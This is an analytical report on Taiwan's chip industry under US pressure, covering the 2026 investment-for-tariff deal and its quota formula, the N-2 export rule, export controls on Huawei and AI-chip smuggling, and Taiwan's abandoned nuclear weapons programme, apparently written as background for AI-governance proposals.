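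Roy thinks the argument makes no sense. An F-35 fighter takes 18 months to build, a Tomahawk missile two years and a destroyer five, so losing Taiwan's chips would slow the arrival of new weapons without disabling the ones America already has. That is a good answer for a short war. In a long one, replacing lost weapons would matter a great deal, and Lutnick's worry would be more reasonable. (Whether American plants would also weaken America's motive to defend Taiwan is a separate dispute.)

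Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's trade negotiators, rejected the demand on 1 October. She said that her team "has never made any commitment to a 50-50 split on chips" and would not agree to one. She objected to fixing Taiwan's share but not to building more plants in the United States, which she agreed to within four months.

Taipei had good reason to keep negotiating. The United States was charging a 20 percent tariff on most Taiwanese goods, while Taiwan's competitors in Japan, South Korea and the European Union paid 15 percent. Washington had exempted chips from that tariff but was investigating whether to tax them separately on national security grounds.

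### The January 2026 agreement

The United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum of understanding on 15 January 2026. Washington does not recognise Taiwan, so the signatories were the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart, which do the work of embassies. The governments did not release the full text at the time, as the law firm Thompson Hine (2026) noted, so most early accounts relied on a U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet, *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*.

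Taiwanese chip and technology companies would invest $250 billion in the United States. Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit, mainly to help smaller suppliers follow the big companies there. In return, the United States would cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent and give favourable treatment to Taiwanese chipmakers that built American plants.

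Under a credit guarantee, if a Taiwanese chemicals supplier borrows to build next to TSMC in Arizona and cannot repay, Taiwan's government covers some or all of the bank's loss. The government therefore puts up little money unless borrowers default. Cheng called this the "Taiwan model", in which companies decide what to invest and the government only backs their loans. He contrasted it with the pledges Japan and South Korea had made.

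The governments described the same bargain quite differently:

| Term | American description | Taiwanese description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company investment | at least $250 billion, all of it new | $250 billion, following the companies' own plans |
| Credit | guarantees of at least $250 billion | guarantees supporting at most $250 billion of lending |
| Purpose | "massive reshoring" of the American chip industry | expansion abroad, with no relocation |

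Taipei appears to have the better case on the credit. According to 高, Taiwan's Cabinet pointed out in July that the formal notice Washington published on 28 May also makes $250 billion the upper limit. It is harder to say how much of the company investment was new. Cheng said the figure came from companies' existing expansion plans, according to The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs*, and TSMC would say only that it invests according to market conditions and customers' needs.

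Lutnick coupled the deal with a threat, telling CNBC that Taiwanese chip companies that did not build in the United States would face a 100 percent tariff. He also gave a new target of bringing 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America.

A second agreement in February covered ordinary trade. Taiwan would remove or reduce 99 percent of its tariff barriers and planned to buy more American goods through 2029, including $44.4 billion of liquefied natural gas and crude oil, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The agreement had to go to Taiwan's legislature, where the opposition has a majority. Shu (2026) reported in *Taiwan-US tariff talks stall as July 24 deadline threatens auto supply chains* that changes to tariffs on American cars were still held up there in July.

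By then the 15 percent rate had become less important because the "reciprocal" tariff it capped had lost its legal basis, as TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026) explains. The United States replaced that tariff with a temporary 10 percent one, which expired on 24 July. It then put a 10 percent duty on certain Taiwanese goods under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. Cheng warned that this rate was not final either, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026), and would depend on an American investigation into alleged "structural excess capacity and production" in Taiwan's manufacturing.

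For the moment, Taiwan's exports faced a lower tariff than the one it had negotiated. But the episode also shows a difficulty with trading factories for tariff cuts. A company can't easily move a fab after building it, even if the tariff terms change, and the main concession had changed twice within about six months.

### How the chip quota works

Section 232 of an American trade law lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. The January deal sets out how any such tariff, which the United States had not yet imposed, would apply to chips from Taiwan. While a Taiwanese company is building a new American fab, it may import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the duty. Once the fab is complete, the multiple falls to 1.5.

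For example, a company building an Arizona fab for 20,000 wafers a month could send its American customers chips from Taiwan equal to 50,000 wafers a month, duty-free, during the approved construction period. (The fact sheet does not give a unit, so counting in wafers is an assumption.) When the fab opens, the allowance drops to 30,000, but the fab itself makes 20,000. The company can therefore still supply 50,000 a month without paying duty, though the share made in Taiwan falls from all of them to 60 percent.

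If the company's customers want 70,000 wafers' worth of chips, it owes duty on the last 20,000, at a reduced rate. It would need American capacity of 28,000 wafers to avoid all duty, because 2.5 times 28,000 is 70,000.

The formula produces the same 40 percent as Lutnick's target. If a company's American output is *u*, the most it can supply duty-free after construction is *u* + 1.5*u*, or 2.5*u*. The American-made share is then 1/2.5, or 40 percent. A company that wants to serve its whole American market duty-free has to make at least 40 percent of those chips in America. The match is probably deliberate, though that is an inference.

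The Decoder reports that Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein, also arrived at 40 percent, by estimating how much of its capacity TSMC would need in the United States for all its exports from Taiwan to be duty-free. The duty-free allowance is 1.5 times TSMC's American capacity, so 40 units of capacity in America would cover the other 60 in Taiwan. TSMC also sells to customers outside America, so it could probably manage with less American capacity.

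The formula does not limit what Taiwan may make. Duty-free exports from Taiwan rise as American production rises, which must have made the clause easier for Cheng to accept. But the formula also ties TSMC's growth at home to its growth in Arizona, at least for chips it sells to Americans.

In June the chip tariff was still not in place, and Cheng wanted Washington to settle each company's quota and exemptions first. Until then, she said of the tariff, "the later the better" (中央社, *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇*, 2026). On 2 September Lutnick said that a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that committed to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). He also expected Taiwan to announce a further $20 billion to $30 billion of investment in the United States the following week (Taipei Times, *Taiwan to announce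 at least US$20bn in US chip investments*, 2026).

### "Impossible"

Cheng responded to the 40 percent target in an interview that the Taiwanese channel CTS broadcast on 8 February 2026. News reports often shorten her reply to "impossible", which makes it sound broader than it was.

Taiwan's vice premier rejected moving 40 percent of the island's existing chip industry to the United States. "I told the U.S. side very clearly -- that's impossible," she said, according to Focus Taiwan's *Moving 40% of Taiwan chip production to U.S. 'impossible': Vice premier* (2026). She said that Taiwan's position came from an ecosystem that had taken decades to develop and that its science parks would not relocate, but that its companies could expand in the United States. Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent* (2026) gives a matching account and includes the statement most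 relevant to an output cap: "Our overall capacity (in Taiwan) will only continue to grow."

Cheng's refusal is therefore compatible with the deal she had just negotiated. Under the quota, a company may well end up making 40 percent of its American customers' chips in America, but it can do so without closing anything in Taiwan if demand keeps growing. Cheng and Lutnick could both claim to have held firm because they were talking about percentages of different things.

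She also said that the most advanced research and manufacturing had to happen first in Taiwan, and that companies would "only rationally expand" abroad after they had built factories at home and confirmed that they could mass-produce there.

### Another $100 billion

On 2 July 2026 Taiwan's economy ministry approved a plan by TSMC to invest $20 billion in its Arizona subsidiary, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026). The same day the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, reassured people in Taiwan that America was unlikely ever to match TSMC's capacity there, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

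In a CNBC interview aired at the start of July, President Trump repeated his claim that Taiwan had taken 100 percent of the chip business and predicted that 40 to 60 percent of chipmaking would be in the United States by the end of his term in January 2029, according to TechNews' *川普再提台灣，稱卸任前 40% 至 60% 晶片製造落腳美國* (2026). The plans announced by the beginning of 2026 would have put 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below in America, and only by the early 2030s. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, adds that this equals only about 10 percent of TSMC's current capacity across all processes. Trump's forecast looks out of reach unless he was counting something much narrower.

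TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment on 16 July, for a total of $265 billion. Four more fabs would bring the Arizona site to 12 facilities. The Commerce Department presented the investment as a result of the January deal, while TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, attributed it to strong demand from American customers over many years. Taiwan's Cabinet called it the company's independent decision. All three accounts could be partly right, since AI companies wanted the chips and the quota gave TSMC another reason to make some of them in Arizona.

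The Cabinet responded with reassurance the same day. Its spokesperson, Michelle Lee, promised "three priorities", which 高 lists in full: Taiwan would keep the largest manufacturing capacity, the most advanced technology and the most complete industrial ecosystem. She said that TSMC was building 13 plants in Taiwan for advanced processes and packaging, and that the government would help find the land, water and power for more. She also said that the whole Taiwanese chip industry's output had risen from about NT$4.3 trillion in 2023 to NT$6.5 trillion in 2025, and was forecast to reach NT$8.4 trillion in 2026. She argued that the industry was growing abroad because it was strong, and was not moving out of Taiwan.

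The figures support her claim that the industry had not shrunk, but they measure the value of output, which can rise much faster than the number of wafers because AI chips have become very valuable. The 13 plants are better evidence of physical growth. TSMC had more plants under construction in Taiwan than the 12 it planned to have in Arizona, some of which it has not begun to build.

### The Arizona ceremony of December 2026

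On 4 December Trump and Lutnick joined Wei in Phoenix to break ground on TSMC's fifth Arizona fab. Wei joked that he had to add another $100 billion every time he met the president. Trump took this as a new pledge, announced a total of $365 billion and wondered aloud about rounding it up to $400 billion. When Lutnick used the old total in his speech, Trump corrected him.

Some American journalists reported new investment, including Fox Business's Stimson (2026) in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*. But TSMC told Taiwan's Central News Agency that its total US investment was still $265 billion, according to 愛傳媒's *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元* (2026), and a company spokesperson told the *Arizona Republic* the same. 找新聞's *川普宣布台積電擴大投資美國3650億美元* (2026) reported on 6 December that the White House was still advertising $365 billion. TSMC's figure is the one to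 use because the company is making the investment.

Lutnick restated the American goal at the ceremony. He said that when Trump took office, American plants made less than 2 percent of the cutting-edge chips Americans used, and that the share was heading for 40 percent and then 50, according to The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026). Stated this way, the demand concerns the chips Americans use, so Taiwan's output could still grow.

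American customers are still some way from that target. The campus already makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, but Nvidia, Apple and others still depend heavily on chips from Taiwan, according to a *New York Times* report that 高 relayed. Trump again threatened tariffs of up to 300 percent on foreign companies that sell in America without building there, according to a news summary that ran alongside 找新聞's article.

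The most important news for Taiwan was TSMC's announcement, in a press release, that Arizona would eventually make chips with its 4-, 3- and 2-nanometre processes and with A14, a 1.4-nanometre process that the company does not expect to mass-produce anywhere until 2028. Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, looked forward to being among the first to use A14 in America. Making A14 chips in Arizona would seem to conflict with the Taiwanese government's promise to keep the newest technology in Taiwan.

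### The N-2 rule

Whether there is a problem depends on Taiwan's N-2 rule, which requires chip plants abroad to use technology at least two generations behind the newest at home. Taiwanese officials often describe the rule but have apparently never written it into a statute.

The legal basis is Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation, which Taiwan's legislature amended in 2025. heise online's *Now official* explains that companies now need the economy ministry's approval for major investments abroad, and that the authorities can attach conditions for reasons such as national security and economic development. The wording is general. The number of generations comes from officials explaining how they mean to use the power. When the amendment passed, Premier Cho Jung-tai spoke of N-1. TechSpot reported that Taiwan's earlier regulations did not explicitly restrict exports of advanced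 chip processes, although a previous economy minister, J.W. Kuo, had cited existing regulations when he said that TSMC could not yet make 2-nanometre chips abroad. (His remarks appear in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese law prevents TSMC from producing 2nm chips overseas*.)

The move to N-2 came later. Tom's Hardware, citing the Central News Agency, reported that the authorities were considering it because they worried that TSMC's American expansion could dilute Taiwan's lead. *Taiwan Reaffirms N-2 Export Limits, Keeping TSMC’s Cutting Edge at Home*, a Particle.news digest of other outlets' coverage, reports that Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy science minister, reaffirmed N-2 as policy, and that an economy ministry official said the ministry's Investment Commission would review large projects case by case. Since the ministry applies the rule through its approvals, ministers can probably tighten or loosen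 it without going back to the legislature.

They also have some freedom in how they count process generations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*, TSMC expected to have two flagship processes from late 2026: an improved 2-nanometre process and A16, which delivers power through the back of the chip and suits AI processors. If A16 counts as a separate generation, older processes become eligible for export sooner.

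The table below shows when a strict N-2 rule would allow each process to leave Taiwan. The dates assume about three years between full generations, as TSMC plans between 2-nanometre chips (late 2025) and A14 (2028), so those after 2028 are extrapolations.

| Process | Status in Arizona | Allowed from, if A16 counts | Allowed from, if A16 does not count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 nm | in production | already allowed | already allowed |
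| 3 nm | high-volume production planned for 2027 | late 2026 | 2028 |
| 2 nm | planned | 2028 | about 2031 |
| A14 | planned | about 2034 | about 2034 |

The 4-nanometre chips now made in Arizona easily comply with the rule, because they belong to the 5-nanometre family and Taiwan has since moved on to 3 and then 2 nanometres. The 3-nanometre line planned for 2027 is the first that might not comply. It fits the rule only if the ministry treats A16 as a new generation. Otherwise, it needs an exception or a return to the N-1 rule.

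A14 is less of a problem than it first appears, because the N-2 rule delays the export of a process but doesn't forbid it, and TSMC's December announcement did not say when A14 would reach Arizona. Under that rule, Taipei can say it kept its word if A14 arrives in the mid-2030s, but not if it arrives in 2030.

Taipei has not announced any relaxation of the rule, and it formally tightened the required gap from one generation to two. But officials' assurances in 2026 were looser than N-2. In February, Cheng said companies should first prove they can mass-produce a process at home, which TSMC could do while keeping Taiwan one generation or less ahead of Arizona. A one-generation gap would also satisfy the Cabinet's July promise to keep "the most advanced technology" in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) describes keeping it there as something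 the government "will work to ensure", which is weaker than a ban. These statements may just be shorthand for N-2, but they would also leave Taipei room to agree if Washington asked for newer processes sooner.

### Growth abroad and output at home

Officials argue that the silicon shield will hold even if some advanced chips are made elsewhere, because Taiwan will have the biggest share of production, the newest processes, and suppliers and engineers that no one else can assemble. Juan Fernando Herrera Ramos, a commentator in Ketagalan Media, calls this approach "managed diffusion" and compares it to letting America make the iPhone 15 while Taiwan makes the 17 and designs the 18. He argues that Taiwan's leverage comes from its capability rather than its capacity, which a rival can buy with enough money and time.

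He accepts that the approach could fail if later American governments pushed hard enough to close the technological gap. The December announcement makes that worry more concrete because it puts four successive generations on the Arizona campus.

The approach also relies on growth, which can hide a decline in Taiwan's share of production. Suppose Taiwan makes 100 units of advanced chips and TSMC's American plants make 5. Some years later, Taiwan makes 130 and the American plants make 50. A minister can truthfully say that Taiwan's output has risen by 30 percent and that no production has moved, but Taiwan's share of the total has fallen from 95 percent to 72. If the island's fabs then stopped, the world would still have 50 units instead of 5, and engineers who knew how to build more.

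In this example, the shield gets stronger if it is measured by production in Taiwan, but weaker if it is measured by how hard Taiwan is to replace. Taiwan's government has mostly emphasized production, citing the industry's rising output and the 13 new plants, while using the N-2 rule to keep Taiwan hard to replace.

An output cap would have the opposite effect to the example, stopping production growth in Taiwan without making Taiwan any easier to replace. It would therefore break the assurance that Cheng and the Cabinet have given most consistently, that capacity in Taiwan will keep growing. This is an inference from their statements about relocation, and no one seems to have asked them about a cap.

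No American official in this dispute has publicly asked Taiwan to make fewer chips. The excess-capacity investigation comes closest, because it is based on the complaint that Taiwan's factories produce too much, but it covers manufacturing in general. American buyers want as many advanced chips as TSMC can make, and the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research expected the investigation to have little effect on those chips, according to TechNews.

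## Limits Taiwan has accepted on who may buy its chips

Taiwan's government is protective of its chip factories but much more willing to accept restrictions on who may buy their chips. Since 2020, TSMC has given up its second-largest customer, the government has blacklisted that customer, and ministers have begun drafting criminal penalties for sending AI chips to China without permission. The United States wanted these restrictions. Taiwan also once announced a restriction on its own initiative, against South Africa, but suspended it two days later.

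### TSMC stops supplying Huawei

In 2019 the Chinese electronics company Huawei accounted for about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue, or nearly $5 billion. Only Apple bought more. TSMC made the processors that Huawei designed for its phones, network equipment and AI servers.

On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department changed its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. Huawei designed its chips with American software, and TSMC made them on production lines that included American machines. The new rule therefore required TSMC to get a licence from Washington before sending the chips to Huawei, even though neither company was American and the chips never entered the United States. In August the department widened the rule to cover chips that Huawei had not designed.

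TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after 15 May and stopped shipping in mid-September, when a grace period ended. It said only that it was complying with the regulations. Taiwan's government had little to justify because it had not ordered the halt. TSMC had announced its first Arizona fab on the day the rule changed. It may have hoped this would earn it an exemption for Huawei, but it didn't get one.

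Losing Huawei's orders did TSMC little financial harm. Chinese customers provided 22 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2020, while Huawei was stocking up, and only 6 percent in the fourth. Yet total revenue rose from about $12.1 billion to $12.7 billion between the two quarters, and the North American share went from 59 to 73 percent. Other companies took the capacity that Huawei left, and TSMC's annual shipments rose from the equivalent of about 10.1 million 12-inch wafers in 2019 to about 12.4 million in 2020 and 14.2 million in 2021.

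TSMC was lucky with the timing, because the pandemic had raised demand for laptops and servers, and phone makers wanted chips for 5G. In a slump, losing such a large customer would probably have left some production lines idle.

### Huawei and SMIC on Taiwan's own list

Taiwan did not blacklist Huawei itself until 2025. Its trade agency keeps a list of foreign organisations that Taiwanese companies may not supply without permission. The agency acts under Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act and relies mainly on the sanctions lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries, according to 中央社訊息平台's *國際貿易署更新戰略性高科技貨品出口實體管理名單 新增納管265個涉武擴活動實體*.

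On 10 June 2025 the agency added Huawei, the Chinese foundry SMIC and some of their subsidiaries to its export control list (Nusca, *Taiwan imposes export controls on Huawei, SMIC*, 2025). They were among 601 new entries, which also included organisations in Russia, Pakistan, Iran and Myanmar (WorldECR, *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list*, 2025). The Taliban and al-Qaeda were already on the list. Taiwanese companies now need government approval to export any product to Huawei or SMIC (Business Recorder, *Taiwan adds Chinese tech champions to export control list*).

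Officials gave national security and the prevention of weapons proliferation as their reasons. The United States had been telling Taipei for years that Huawei was helping the Chinese military, and Lai's government now agreed, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). A more immediate reason may also have been that American restrictions alone had not kept TSMC's work away from Huawei. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights had found a die made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI accelerators, apparently because another customer had ordered it.

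Taiwan's chipmakers probably lost very little business because of the listing. TSMC had dropped Huawei nearly five years earlier, and SMIC is a rival foundry, so it buys more materials, equipment and services than finished processors from Taiwan. Smaller companies that supply those goods and services had more to lose. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Taiwan's ruling party of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US".

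The trade agency added another 265 organisations and removed 13 in June 2026, bringing the total to more than 11,480. It relies on foreign lists, but Taipei decides which names to copy. In August a Taiwanese researcher urged the government to review the organisations that Washington had listed before 2022 and fill gaps in Taiwan's list, but not to adopt every American designation automatically, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026).

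### Two days of restrictions on South Africa

South Africa, which recognises Beijing, had been pressing Taiwan to move its de facto embassy out of the capital, Pretoria. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan's economy ministry announced that exporters would soon need permission to send 47 kinds of product, including chips, to South Africa. Officials said South Africa's conduct had harmed Taiwan's national and public security.

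Taipei suspended the plan two days later, after South Africa offered talks. The restriction had not yet taken effect, so it did not reduce TSMC's sales or production. South Africa is in any case a tiny market for Taiwanese semiconductors.

Unlike the others, this restriction was not requested by any foreign government. Taipei may have reversed it quickly because it was embarrassed by its own threat, or because the threat had worked. Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung's comments soon afterwards are consistent with either explanation. According to the Bloomberg report, Lin said Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors but would have to respond if others harmed its interests.

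Taipei has good reason to be wary of such threats. Its leaders tell foreign governments that Taiwan is a dependable supplier, and cutting off chips in a quarrel over an office would give customers a reason to look elsewhere. An output cap agreed by many countries would be easier to defend, since Taiwan would not be singling anyone out.

### Making AI chip smuggling a crime

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. But in June 2026, sending Nvidia servers from Taiwan to China without American permission was still not an export crime under Taiwanese law. Although China was on Taiwan's list of restricted destinations, the controls covered only 12 categories of chipmaking equipment, not chips themselves, as Taiwan's public broadcaster explained in *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (2026).

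Prosecutors therefore had to find another offence, and in May 2026 the authorities made their first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers, for falsifying documents. The authorities suspected that at least one batch of servers had already gone through Japan to Hong Kong, but they did not mention this in their press release. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung have since charged eight people over servers made by the American company Super Micro.

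Bloomberg reported in June that Taipei was considering a much broader control, which would cover every customer in China and probably apply to AI chips above a certain processing power, as the American rules do. The economy ministry responded that it was discussing high-end chips with Washington, citing national security and international trends in export control, according to 中央社's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴？* (2026). A week later, the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that work on amending the law had begun but that other ministries would have to agree, according to TechNews' *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* (2026).

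In October Kung confirmed that AI servers and advanced chips would go on the control list and that sending them to China without permission would become a crime, according to 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026). The penalty would be up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Kung said that Taiwan's measures would correspond to American ones because of commitments in the February trade agreement. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, reported that the ministry planned to align Taiwan's regulations with the foreign direct product rule, which ended TSMC's sales to Huawei.

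Taiwan could extend its export controls on chips by amending the law or by public notice. Some legislators have proposed a new Article 13-2 of the Foreign Trade Act, which would control certain chips, key wafer materials, components and equipment. Their bill would also raise the penalties, ban rerouting through third countries and require courts to confiscate illegal profits. At a legislative hearing on 2 November, the law professor Lin Chin-fu argued that the ministry could instead extend its control list by public notice. That would be quicker, and the existing penalties would apply, but heavier penalties would need approval from the legislature, which the opposition controls.

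Neither change appears to have taken effect by early December. On 6 December the ministry said only that it was "reviewing supporting measures" to expand the controls, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*. *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two governments were jointly investigating servers smuggled to China through third countries. Nvidia had announced two days earlier that it was re-examining some shipments in Taiwan.

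So far, American rules have burdened companies more than Taiwanese ones. The server maker Gigabyte has paused some orders to Southeast Asia while it waits for export permits, after Washington moved in November to require more licences, according to 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制* (2026). The region accounts for 20 to 25 percent of Gigabyte's server business, though the company says overall demand has not fallen. A Taiwanese control would add paperwork and take away illegal sales to China.

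Chinese retaliation could cost Taiwan much more. Chips and parts for information technology make up more than 80 percent of Taiwan's exports to China, and most of these are not the AI chips that the new controls would cover. In April China brought in rules that let it retaliate against foreigners who block its access to key products. The economist Wu Chia-hsun warned that Taiwanese engineers living in Shanghai and other Chinese cities could face conflicting Taiwanese and Chinese laws and be prevented from leaving.

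### Fewer customers or fewer chips

A ban on some buyers reduces output only if the remaining buyers want less than the factories can make. Suppose Taiwan can produce 100,000 AI accelerators a month and customers want 130,000, of which 20,000 would go to China. If Taiwan bans sales to China, it still has orders for 110,000, so its factories keep running at capacity. An output cap of 80,000 would cut production by 20,000 whoever the customers are.

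The AI chip market in 2026 looks a lot like this example because manufacturing capacity is short. If a smuggler can't send a server to Shenzhen, a lawful buyer will probably take it. Taipei can therefore restrict Chinese customers and still keep its promise that capacity at home will grow.

Limits on who may buy chips would also affect the silicon shield differently from a cap on production. When TSMC dropped Huawei, its sales shifted towards North America, so American companies came to rely more on Taiwan. Whether such bans make China rely less on Taiwan is disputed. A cap on every producer would not shift sales in this way, and it would reduce Taiwan's revenue unless prices rose enough to compensate.

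### How much choice Taiwan had

These episodes could mean that Taiwan accepts limits on its customers when they bring it closer to Washington and leave production intact. The restrictions Washington wanted have lasted or are moving forward, while the one Taipei came up with itself ended after two days. A Chinese expert quoted in Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) makes a hostile version of the same argument, calling the chip industry a "certificate of loyalty" that Taiwan's ruling party uses to please the United States.

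But the claim about production is an untested guess. None of the four restrictions threatened Taiwan's total output for long, so they don't show how Taipei would respond to one that did. South Africa is also weak evidence about the American connection, because Taipei had received an offer of talks and had less reason to continue.

A sceptic would also object to the word "accepts", at least for 2020. TSMC could not run its fabs without American machines and software, so defying the Huawei rule might have cost it far more than 14 percent of its revenue. The company obeyed a foreign law because it had no practical way to refuse, so its compliance is almost no evidence of what Taiwan's government wanted.

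Taipei had more freedom to choose in 2025 and 2026. American rules already applied to the chips, and Taiwan could have left Washington to enforce them. Instead it put Huawei on its own list and promised to prosecute smugglers in its own courts. It made that promise while negotiating over tariffs, so it had something to gain, but the slow progress since then suggests that Taiwan kept some control over the details. One of Bloomberg's sources said in June that Taipei had not fully decided how far to follow American policy, and six months later the government still had not announced a starting date.

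Taiwan also has its own reason to keep advanced AI chips from China's armed forces, which could use them in an attack on the island. It would have this reason even if Washington were indifferent. This motive may explain the blacklist and the planned criminal penalties better than loyalty or compulsion does.

That motive would not easily extend to the proposals for slowing AI. Plan A would require chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers, a rule similar to the controls Taiwan is now drafting. But China would help run the system and receive some of the chips, so Taiwan's record of refusing Chinese customers is poor evidence that it would welcome auditors from China.

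## How Taiwan gave up its nuclear weapons programme

Unlike the limits on who may buy Taiwan's chips, an earlier American demand took away something that Taipei thought it needed to survive. From the mid-1960s Taiwan worked in secret towards a nuclear bomb, which its leaders hoped would deter a Chinese attack. The United States pressed them for about fifteen years to stop, and in 1988 they did.

### Why Taipei wanted a bomb

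China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Taiwan was then a dictatorship under Chiang Kai-shek, whose Nationalist forces had retreated there in 1949 after losing China's civil war. Chiang told American officials that Taiwan could be "wiped out in one attack", according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Nuclear History*. The United States was bound by treaty to defend the island. But in a State Department record from the month of the test, a Taiwanese official said the ordinary man in Taipei feared that three small bombs could destroy the main cities, and would hardly be consoled by American retaliation after he was dead.

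By 1967 the defence ministry had a $140 million plan that included buying a reactor from the German company Siemens. The deal fell through, apparently because the physicist Wu Ta-you convinced Chiang that the plan cost too much and would lead to a confrontation with Washington (Burr, 1999, *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976*). But the work continued. In 1968 Taiwan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans members that didn't already have nuclear weapons from acquiring them. A year later it bought a research reactor from Canada, the same model India used to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

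As uranium fuel burns in a reactor, some of it turns into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb only after a reprocessing plant dissolves the intensely radioactive used fuel and separates the plutonium out. Taiwan had only a small reprocessing laboratory, so the United States spent much of the 1970s trying to stop Taiwan from getting a full plant.

American policy was also making the bomb more attractive. Washington cut military aid from $30 million a year to $7 million in 1970, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. The last of about 8,000 American troops stationed in Taiwan left in 1979. Chiang Ching-kuo, who succeeded his father as leader, wrote to President Ford twice seeking reassurance. Ford's second reply offered only a "prudent regard for the vital interests of your people".

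In 1972 the CIA estimated that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device. It also thought that Taipei would think long and carefully before taking any step that might endanger relations with the United States. Taiwan's leaders wanted a bomb because they doubted American protection, but they could lose what protection they had if Washington caught them building one.

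### Repeated promises

*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) collects declassified documents for the National Security Archive, an American research organisation. The documents show that, several times, American officials found suspicious work, Taipei promised to stop, and some of the work went on.

| Year | What Washington found | What Taipei promised | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
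| 1973 | attempts to buy a reprocessing plant in Europe | to drop the purchase | talks with a Dutch firm by 1976 |
| 1976 | a secret effort to acquire reprocessing technology | no reprocessing of any kind | more contact with the Dutch firm |
| 1977 | research better suited to weapons than to power | to accept wide limits and suspend the reactor | signs of uranium enrichment work |
| 1978 | possible enrichment at a military institute | never to develop a nuclear device | a secret reprocessing plant in the 1980s |
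| 1988 | the secret plant | to close the reactor and give up the work | no known revival |

The United States made its most far-reaching demands of the decade in 1977, after an inspector found an unmonitored exit in the pond that held the Canadian reactor's used fuel, through which someone could have removed plutonium. On 28 March, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the US ambassador, Leonard Unger, delivered a formal note to Chiang Ching-kuo. It required Taiwan to suspend the reactor, send all its plutonium to the United States and end work on materials that could go into weapons. Taiwan also had to avoid any activity that, after consultation with Washington, turned out to be useful for making a nuclear explosive, which gave the Americans something close to a veto over its nuclear research.

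Chiang accepted, and the reactor's operators shut it down, telling most of the staff that the shutdown was routine maintenance. Unger reported that the leadership was making an honest but reluctant effort to comply, and American teams came back to check.

In 1978 one of these teams visited the Chungshan Institute, a military research centre whose director had not wanted to let them in. The team suspected the institute of secretly enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. When Unger raised the matter, Chiang complained that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". But within a week he gave Washington a more categorical promise than before.

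American officials were unsure whether Taiwan was developing nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, an internal briefing from about September 1978 found no evidence of a weapons development programme, while the embassy concluded that year that Taiwan was keeping the weapons "option open". Later research supports the embassy's conclusion. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, describes a two-decade weapons programme hidden behind civilian cover stories.

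### Chang Hsien-yi and the shutdown

In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered Taiwan's nuclear institute to become able to produce weapons within three to six months of a decision, about as long as the armed forces thought they could hold out against a Chinese invasion. Taiwan did not plan to build a stockpile, but it began building a secret plant to separate plutonium, in breach of its earlier promises.

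Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, became a CIA informant in 1984 and met his case officer every few months in safe houses around Taipei, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. The CIA asked him to confirm intelligence and photograph documents. Chang told CNN that he had taken seriously the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's warning that China would use force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons.

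The CIA took Chang and his family to the United States in January 1988, the same month that Chiang Ching-kuo died. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the Reagan administration had feared that Hau might seize power after Chiang's death and order a bomb built. The administration could now confront the new president, Lee Teng-hui, with evidence that Taiwan could not deny.

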